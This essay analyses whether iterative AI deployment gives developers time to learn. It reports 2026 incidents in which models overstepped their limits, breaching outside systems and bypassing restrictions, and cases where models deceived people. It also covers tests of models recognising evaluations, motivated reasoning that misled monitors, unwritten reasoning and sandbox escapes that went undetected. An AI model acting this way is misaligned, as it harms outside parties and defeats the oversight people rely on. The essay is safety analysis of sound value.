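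A flattering model can seriously harm individuals, but society as a whole survives and can respond. The people harmed, however, did not agree to take part in the developer's learning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". The waiting model is worse because its first visible failure comes only when people can no longer correct it. Releasing weaker versions first does not help with this failure because the weaker versions do not share it.

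A developer that runs a flattering model on its own servers can bring back the previous version. It can't do this with a model that people have downloaded, and Solaiman notes that users of such models can also remove the safety controls. Developers don't always control when a model becomes downloadable. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers first, but somebody leaked the model's parameters after 12 days. Some effects of a release also remain after a model is withdrawn. ChatGPT, as Mowshowitz points out, set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, which OpenAI could not have undone by withdrawing the product. The developer of the waiting model may be unable to switch it off, and switching it off would not reverse what it had already done.

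Lessons about flattery should carry over to later models as long as its cause stays the same. If a model flatters because users reward agreement, changing the reward should help later models trained in a similar way. A fix for deception is harder to trust when researchers have tried it only on models that had little to gain from deceiving anyone. In 2023 OpenAI said that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on people's ability to supervise AI. MIRI criticises the 2025 statement for leaving this out. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ too much from earlier ones. Developers may get only one attempt at the first system able to defeat them, but they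 can still learn a great deal from weaker models before then.

The learning cycle runs from the appearance of a failure to a check that the repair works. Gradual release leaves enough time for learning if this cycle is shorter than the gap between steps in capability. Otherwise each lesson comes too late to be used in the next system. Flattery is easy to reproduce, so its cycle can be short. Leaded petrol, one of Wentworth's examples, made engines run more smoothly straight away, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to show. If a model waits before misbehaving, the cycle can't begin until it acts.

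Developers can help bring these conditions about. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) criticises Wentworth for ignoring how strongly people's choices before AGI may affect whether iteration works. A company can keep a model on its own servers, start with trusted users, and take smaller steps with longer gaps. It can also try to expose a waiting model early by making it think it has power in a secure test, though this works only if the model doesn't recognise the test. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training and carefully work towards one that always accepts it. Its author still expects that trying to build a correctable superintelligence would probably fail.

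### Unproven assumptions and the bounded gap

MIRI's reply, part of a series in which each author speaks only for themselves, is mainly about the burden of proof. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and takes it as a reason to learn from deployment, but MIRI argues that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, a company should wait to build it until it knows how to avoid that outcome. MIRI says that OpenAI instead relies on unproven assumptions about how things could go right, the biggest being that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe, so nobody knows which point it would reach first.

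MIRI overstates its case when it reads OpenAI as claiming that only continued work on frontier models yields meaningful evidence. OpenAI wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. MIRI's point about the burden of proof is stronger, because OpenAI accepts that failures could include an irrecoverable loss of human thriving but does not specify in its statement how reliable this learning process must be before the company depends on it to prevent such a loss.

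Researchers at OpenAI have since answered objections of this kind, though not MIRI's reply itself. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He sees no very significant scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, so he thinks developers can use models to monitor other models. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that monitoring misses things and that models may recognise tests. Observed alignment can therefore differ from actual alignment, but he argued that the gap is bounded.

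Suppose people could score alignment out of 100 and some use of AI required a score of at least 90. If observed alignment could exceed actual alignment by at most 5 points, an observed score of 96 would be good enough. If the gap had no limit, even a perfect observed score wouldn't show that actual alignment had reached 90. So Barak needs the gap to have a limit that is small enough to be useful and doesn't grow as models become more capable. His critics replied that developers train away the misalignment they can see, so observed alignment will rise whether or not actual alignment does.

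Barak's bound is plausible for faults like flattery, where a model is still trying to do roughly what people asked. It is much less plausible for the waiting model, and Barak warns that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. His case depends on schemers remaining absent, and on developers being able to tell if they appeared.

Another OpenAI safety researcher argued that people can measure problems along a particular path to recursive self-improvement, try to fix them, and in this way study whether the path is on track to be safe. If the fixes didn't work, researchers would have evidence for slowing down. The researcher admitted that this carries more risk than establishing safety beforehand, but thought it more tractable. The plan works only if evidence of failure arrives while people can still act on it.

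To defend the bound, OpenAI's researchers would have to measure it. They could train faults into models, including some hidden ones, and ask colleagues who don't know what the faults are to look for them with the methods the company uses in deployment. The share of faults the colleagues missed would give an estimate of the gap. That share would need to stay small over several generations of models. The planted faults would also need to resemble natural ones, which is hard to establish for natural faults that nobody has found. The company would also have to say beforehand which results would make it stop. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance between benefits and harms shifted, but it didn't name any such results.

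To show that the loop will fail, MIRI would need its own evidence that ordinary training tends to produce a waiting model, or that such a model would also escape methods that examine its internal computations. The possibility of a waiting model is not enough. MIRI needs much less to show that companies should not yet rely on the loop. It can point out that neither OpenAI's statement nor Barak's post estimates how likely the loop is to succeed.

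### Alignment and society's adaptation

OpenAI also defends iterative deployment as a way to give society time to adapt, which is a separate benefit from learning how to align models. To adapt, people mainly need to see what AI systems can do. A school can change its exams after seeing essays written by AI, and a bank can change its identity checks after hearing a cloned voice, without knowing why the systems behave as they do. Developers trying to align the next model, however, need to know how it would act in situations that haven't arisen yet. Even in a country with good AI laws, retrained workers and strong cyber defences, a developer could release a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do harm.

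The lessons from the GPT-2 release were social. The release showed how readily people believe machine-written articles and how hard those articles are to detect, but not how to make a later model follow its developers' intentions.

Alignment can also improve faster than society adapts. Barak thinks that alignment is improving, but that society is not ready for biological and cyber threats, economic disruption or new dangers to democracy from AI, and shows no sign of getting ready. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, though he considers a pause impractical and doubts that governments would use the time wisely. OpenAI's 2023 plan likewise said that slowing down might be important for society even if the technical work on alignment did not require it. Conversely, a pace that legislatures and schools can manage may still be too fast for the people trying to find out whether the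 next model is safe.

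## What gradual release has caught and what it can miss

In April 2025, ChatGPT users found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model, made it praise poor ideas and encourage doubtful decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favourable results.

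The fault was visible, survivable and reversible, as learning from release requires. Users' complaints exposed it, but their ratings had also helped to cause it. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

OpenAI's long-running model of 2026, which disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, is better evidence that developers can learn about alignment from the loop, because its fault lay in how it pursued its goals. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction. This one often kept looking for a way past it, and in one case it succeeded after an hour. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome OpenAI would never have approved.

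After pausing access and adding new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the model's behavior varies between runs, so a good replay result may be partly luck, and because OpenAI designed the repair, ran the test and graded the result itself.

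One of the model's failures also affected people outside the company. It published a research result on a public site after OpenAI staff had told it to share the result only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it, and six later records in the same public contest cite it. Nobody seems to have been harmed. But if the model had published something dangerous, people would likewise have read it before OpenAI closed the submission.

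### Failures during testing

Iterative deployment assumes that a developer decides when a model first interacts with the outside world. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test went past their restrictions and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pachocki says the agents kept to the limit on manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Releasing the models to the public in smaller steps could not have protected Hugging Face, because the breach happened before any release.

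The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month, in a test that asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it acted against a software developer unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

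The institute's response largely followed the theory of gradual release. Its security monitoring detected suspicious traffic, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. They paused the riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests. They resumed most of the work about two months later, as described in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

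Anthropic took much longer to notice a similar failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some relevant records, so it discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

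That last result is reassuring about how often such cases happen, but the January case went unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had records of it all along. A developer can have all the evidence of a failure and still miss it until someone looks in the right place.

The AISI and Anthropic tests ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released models, so the rate of nine runs in 43 is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. It is better evidence about the work described in visions of abundance, where an AI would pursue a hard goal for days with wide access to the outside world. Everyone involved could learn from these failures because they were small enough to recover from. A decision to start with a limited release played no part in keeping the Hugging Face breach that small.

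### Why a falling failure rate is ambiguous

Developers who repair a fault want to see it less often in the next model. But a lower failure rate in tests can mislead them because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the rate can fall because the model has become better aligned or because it has become better at recognizing tests.

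Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used out-of-bounds resources in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

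The following calculation assumes, for illustration, that both figures came from the same test. If suspecting that it was being tested didn't change the model's behavior, it would break bounds in 3.1% of cases either way. If it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, all its failures would fall in the 4% of cases where it suspected nothing, and its failure rate there would be 3.1 divided by 4, or about 78%. So the 3.1% figure could come from a model that is almost always safe or from one that is usually unsafe when it thinks nobody is testing it.

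The 78% is not an estimate, because the real figures come from different tests and a model that considers a possibility has not necessarily accepted it. The two results show that Mythos 5.2 stays within bounds far more often than Mythos 5 under Anthropic's test conditions, but they don't show how much more often it would do so in ordinary use. They also don't show that the improvement is fake, since a model may notice a test and behave well for the same reasons it would anywhere else. Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

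The institute met the same problem when it reinvestigated its July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the original exercise to count how often each attempted a full attack on somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which had raised it in only 2% of its runs, so the researchers could not confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment. The technology site XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

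OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, attempted the full attack more often. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. This seems to count against Pachocki's claim that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as a game in which nobody could get hurt. The researchers point out that its actions were still outside its instructions. A rising failure rate can therefore be ambiguous too, though a developer would be unwise to dismiss it.

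A low score can also mean that the model was not capable enough to do harm. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it wrote down was that it expected practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. Both scored zero, but a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles, and the weaker model's good behaviour would have given no warning. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose across OpenAI's models, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

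They also found that asking a model what it would be wrong to do is a poor way to learn what it will do. Anyone who tested Mythos 5 only by questioning it would have concluded that it had good values. They returned the model to the middle of the original task and changed the summary of earlier work that it relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, if asked, that continuing would harm somebody and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

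Testers can reduce some of this ambiguity by altering a model internally so that it does not believe it is being tested, as Anthropic has done. They could also report failure rates separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion in the same test, which would replace the arithmetic above with a measurement. But if a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, very few runs without signs of suspicion are left for comparison, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

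### Reading a model's written reasoning

Much of what researchers know about these failures comes from chains of thought. OpenAI's long-running model wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing a safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading the reasoning was crucial to understanding the July incident.

Developers also use monitoring to catch failures as they happen. Typically, a second AI model reads the first model's actions, reasoning or both, and can block a step or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

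Pachocki explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning seemed promising. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. If OpenAI punished the model for writing down such intentions, the model might learn to act on them without writing them down. The company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from this pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by researchers from several competing developers, recommended the method but warned that it was fragile and let some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

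One threat to monitoring models' written reasoning is that models need to write less of it. The UK institute measures this with mathematics problems that a model must solve without showing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, whereas no model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. A plan that fits into 40 minutes of a student's work could be fairly elaborate, and a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss it.

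This is hard to avoid because the first stage of training is meant to reduce a model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), the press has reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which allows more reasoning without writing, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

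Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may not be able to disguise it from a monitor. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more training after the first stage seemed to reduce their control. By November there was less reassuring evidence. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models, can increase this control. In the institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out whatever the testers told them to omit, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models do this in real use without being told to.

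Mythos 5 poses a different difficulty, because it wrote a lot of reasoning and much of it was wrong. It often concluded that the developer it was attacking was a simulated character, on grounds that did not support this. All the faulty arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured continuing the task, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. A monitor that reads such reasoning finds a seemingly sensible explanation of why the action is harmless. Anthropic had already noted this problem in an earlier incident of its own involving Mythos 5, in which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour. A model can mislead a monitor in this way without hiding anything, by giving it the same bad argument that the model itself relied on.

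A monitor can ignore a model's reasoning and check only its actions, but this also has weaknesses. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of all its runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test therefore shows what the model can do when told to escape and poorly guarded, but provides little evidence about what it would choose to do.

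In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from the institute's tests that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The developers largely agree. OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that the model's reasoning remains legible and informative and that the company has seen no spontaneous attempts at concealment.

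The training that makes models more capable is also making them less likely to explain their actions, which matters more for iterative deployment than any single incident. OpenAI could diagnose its long-running model quickly partly because the model explained what it was doing. A later model with the same fault might leave only a list of actions, each acceptable by itself, and the developer would take longer to find the cause or miss it.

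### Proposed remedies

Researchers might train models to keep their reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that doing so improved monitorability across several settings, including in models where it had already declined. The paper focuses on cases where the reasoning omits information a monitor would need to predict the model's behaviour. It leaves open how well the gains would survive further training or hold up in a model that tries to evade its monitor. The approach is also in tension with Pachocki's rule of leaving the reasoning alone, because it puts training pressure on text that OpenAI has tried to protect from it. A model under that pressure might learn to write reasoning that satisfies the training objective without revealing more about anything else.

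OpenAI has also begun to use the kind of monitor that Pachocki hopes for, with direct access to a model's internal computations. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system for internal use that starts with activation probes, small detectors that look for signs of trouble in those computations. An AI reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond. These probes may still detect signs of trouble if a model can reason without writing.

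It is uncertain how much other monitoring methods can replace visible reasoning. The UK institute thinks none can fully do so yet. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model, argues that the company has no promising backup and that monitoring through reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now. It also complains that OpenAI uses no other methods of looking inside its models. That no longer fits the system OpenAI described in October, which includes probes, but having probes doesn't show that they work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose how monitorable their models' reasoning is. This would let outsiders see the decline in monitorability but would not stop it.

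OpenAI checks its layered system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. The tests on recorded incidents measure how well the system catches failures people have already found. The audits could find unfamiliar failures, if the auditors can recognise one that the model has not described. Pachocki expects AI progress in general to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

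## How much time is left for learning between releases

OpenAI and Anthropic now release a flagship model roughly every two to four months. If learning from one release takes longer than that, the next model comes out before the lessons can be applied to it. The table covers OpenAI's main models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2.

| Developer | Model | Release | Time since the row above |
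|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | |
| | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | about 14 months |
| | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 days |
| | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 days |
| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 days |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 days |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 259 days |
| | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | about 2½ months |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | nearly 2 months |
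| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 days |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 days |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 124 days |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Most dates up to February 2026 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and AI News Today. For the later OpenAI models, Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) dates GPT-5.5 and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* dates Astra. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* puts the general release of GPT-5.6 nearly two months before Astra's. Aesop Academy (2026) dates Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Fable 5.1.

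The gaps between releases have been much shorter since 2024 than the 14 months after GPT-4, but they have not shrunk steadily. Some of them also depend on which models the table includes. The 259-day gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and GPT-5.4. Anthropic launched Opus 5 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 costs less to run than Fable 5, but DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it is better than Fable 5 at many tasks.

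### Counting releases and measuring steps

Published counts seem to disagree on whether releases are becoming more frequent. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which an AI search tool compiled automatically, covers 223 public language models from ten large developers, including 63 from OpenAI, 27 from Anthropic and 26 from Google. It counts 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz counted about 20 models a month from major developers since November 2025 and found a flat trend.

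The two counts mostly cover different periods. Keenable's count rose between 2023 and 2025, and Tunguz started counting when that rise was nearly over. Keenable counted 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 94 for the full year, which would be only 12% more than in 2025. Tunguz's monthly total is more than twice as high, presumably because he used a broader catalogue.

Both sources also give a stricter measure. Keenable counted the 27 models that took the outright lead on a benchmark index, even if only by a fraction of a point. The gap between new leaders, averaged over the latest five, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Tunguz counted only gains of at least three points in the best score on another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The median gap between those gains was about 3.5 months.

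Keenable's figure is also a poor guide to how long any one company has to learn between releases, because the lead moves from one company to another. If three developers each release a model every 90 days, evenly spaced, a new leader can appear every 30 days, but each developer still has 90 days to learn from one model before it releases the next.

The size of the capability gain between releases matters more for learning than the number of releases. A developer can release ten cheaper variants of a familiar model without needing to learn much, but may need to learn a lot about a single model that works alone for days when its predecessor managed an hour. The speed of capability growth is therefore a more useful measure than the frequency of releases.

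Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general capability index, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. Progress seems to have sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. To check that it was not mistaking frequent releases for fast progress, Epoch AI also drew straight lines between successive records and compared progress day by day. Its broad conclusions held.

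At two to three times the earlier speed, a gap of 3.5 months brings as much progress on these measures as 7 to 10.5 months did before. The speedup may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. This limit is not reassuring for alignment, which is hard to check and may not have sped up at all.

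### How long outside testers get

Outside testers have often had much less time than the full gap between model releases. In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had cut testing to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

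The documented testing times are more mixed. Miclchen used Claude to collect them from developers' and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 but did not state how long each had access, so the six months may describe the whole effort rather than any one tester's time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. For o3 and its smaller sibling, OpenAI reported that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. On either account, METR had longer with o3 than with the two earlier models, even if other testers had only days.

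GPT-5 had the longest documented testing window of any recent model in miclchen's list. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. METR had exactly 20 weekdays if it kept its access until the day before release, but it shared its preliminary results on the 17th of them.

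Testers had less time with later models. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, also had access but gave no formal assessment, because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they can't make up for the lost time by running more tests at once.

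Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, correct their mistakes and run the tests again, but that longer testing also takes up developers' staff and can interfere with release schedules. Four weeks of testing would have filled more than a third of the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic would still have needed time to act on the results. Testers can continue after a release, but by then the public is using the model.

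### Learning inside the company

Developers have more time to learn about a new model than release dates suggest, because their staff use it first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says this internal deployment lasts weeks or months. Anthropic, for example, made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer can complete a learning cycle in that period, as OpenAI did when it paused and repaired its long-running model.

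The danger also starts before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders can't help much at this stage because they have never seen the model, so they can't complain about it as ChatGPT's users did about flattery.

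METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far to look inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

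METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

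METR reached that fairly reassuring result partly because the models of the time needed written reasoning for hard tasks. Astra, released in September, needed it much less, so within about six months the result had become much weaker evidence about the safety of the most advanced models. METR had warned that robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the following months.

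The public learned of these findings later still, because METR finished its assessment period on 16 March but didn't publish until 19 May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between those dates. METR accepted some of that delay to get the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could redact its private information. METR also admits that it needed good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

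METR had more editorial freedom than usual because the companies had no right to approve the public report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves what outside testers publish. METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June account of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR prefers to assess whole companies periodically, regardless of release dates, because a misaligned model can do harm well before its release.

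### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as its staff do. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require some redactions.

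The first results came within three weeks, so evaluators can now learn almost as early as Anthropic does. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave other researchers unable to check much of METR's reasoning, so everyone else has to trust METR.

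OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but thinks it does not keep Altman's promise.

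Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that criticism. The nonprofit will have six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's alignment tests work, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. It can report alarming findings about the internal model to a safety committee of OpenAI's board.

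*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. This is a real improvement on the days Apollo had with Opus 4.6. But four months is longer than most of the recent gaps between releases in the table, so OpenAI may well release another flagship before Apollo finishes. Findings about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models would still mostly apply, as long as the company keeps using the same methods, but a warning about a particular model could come too late to affect its release.

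### When small, frequent steps help

A defender of gradual release can answer that short gaps are intentional. The idea of iterative deployment is to take small, frequent steps, because a model that differs little from the last is less likely to fail in a wholly new way. If it does fail, engineers have fewer changes to search for the cause. On this view, a company that released one model a year would have more time to learn between releases, but each release would be a much bigger jump.

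Smaller, more frequent releases make development safer if developers learn from each release before making the next. Suppose capability rises by one point a month and learning from a release takes two weeks. A developer that releases every three months takes steps of three points. If it releases monthly instead, each new model is only one point beyond a model it has already learned from.

Now suppose the learning cycle takes three months. With a release every three months, each new model is still three points beyond the last one the developer has learned from. Monthly releases cut the steps to one point, but the latest model the developer has finished learning from is then three releases back, so the distance is again three points. More frequent releases can't bring that distance below the amount capability grows during one learning cycle. To reduce it further, the developer has to learn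 faster or slow the growth in capability.

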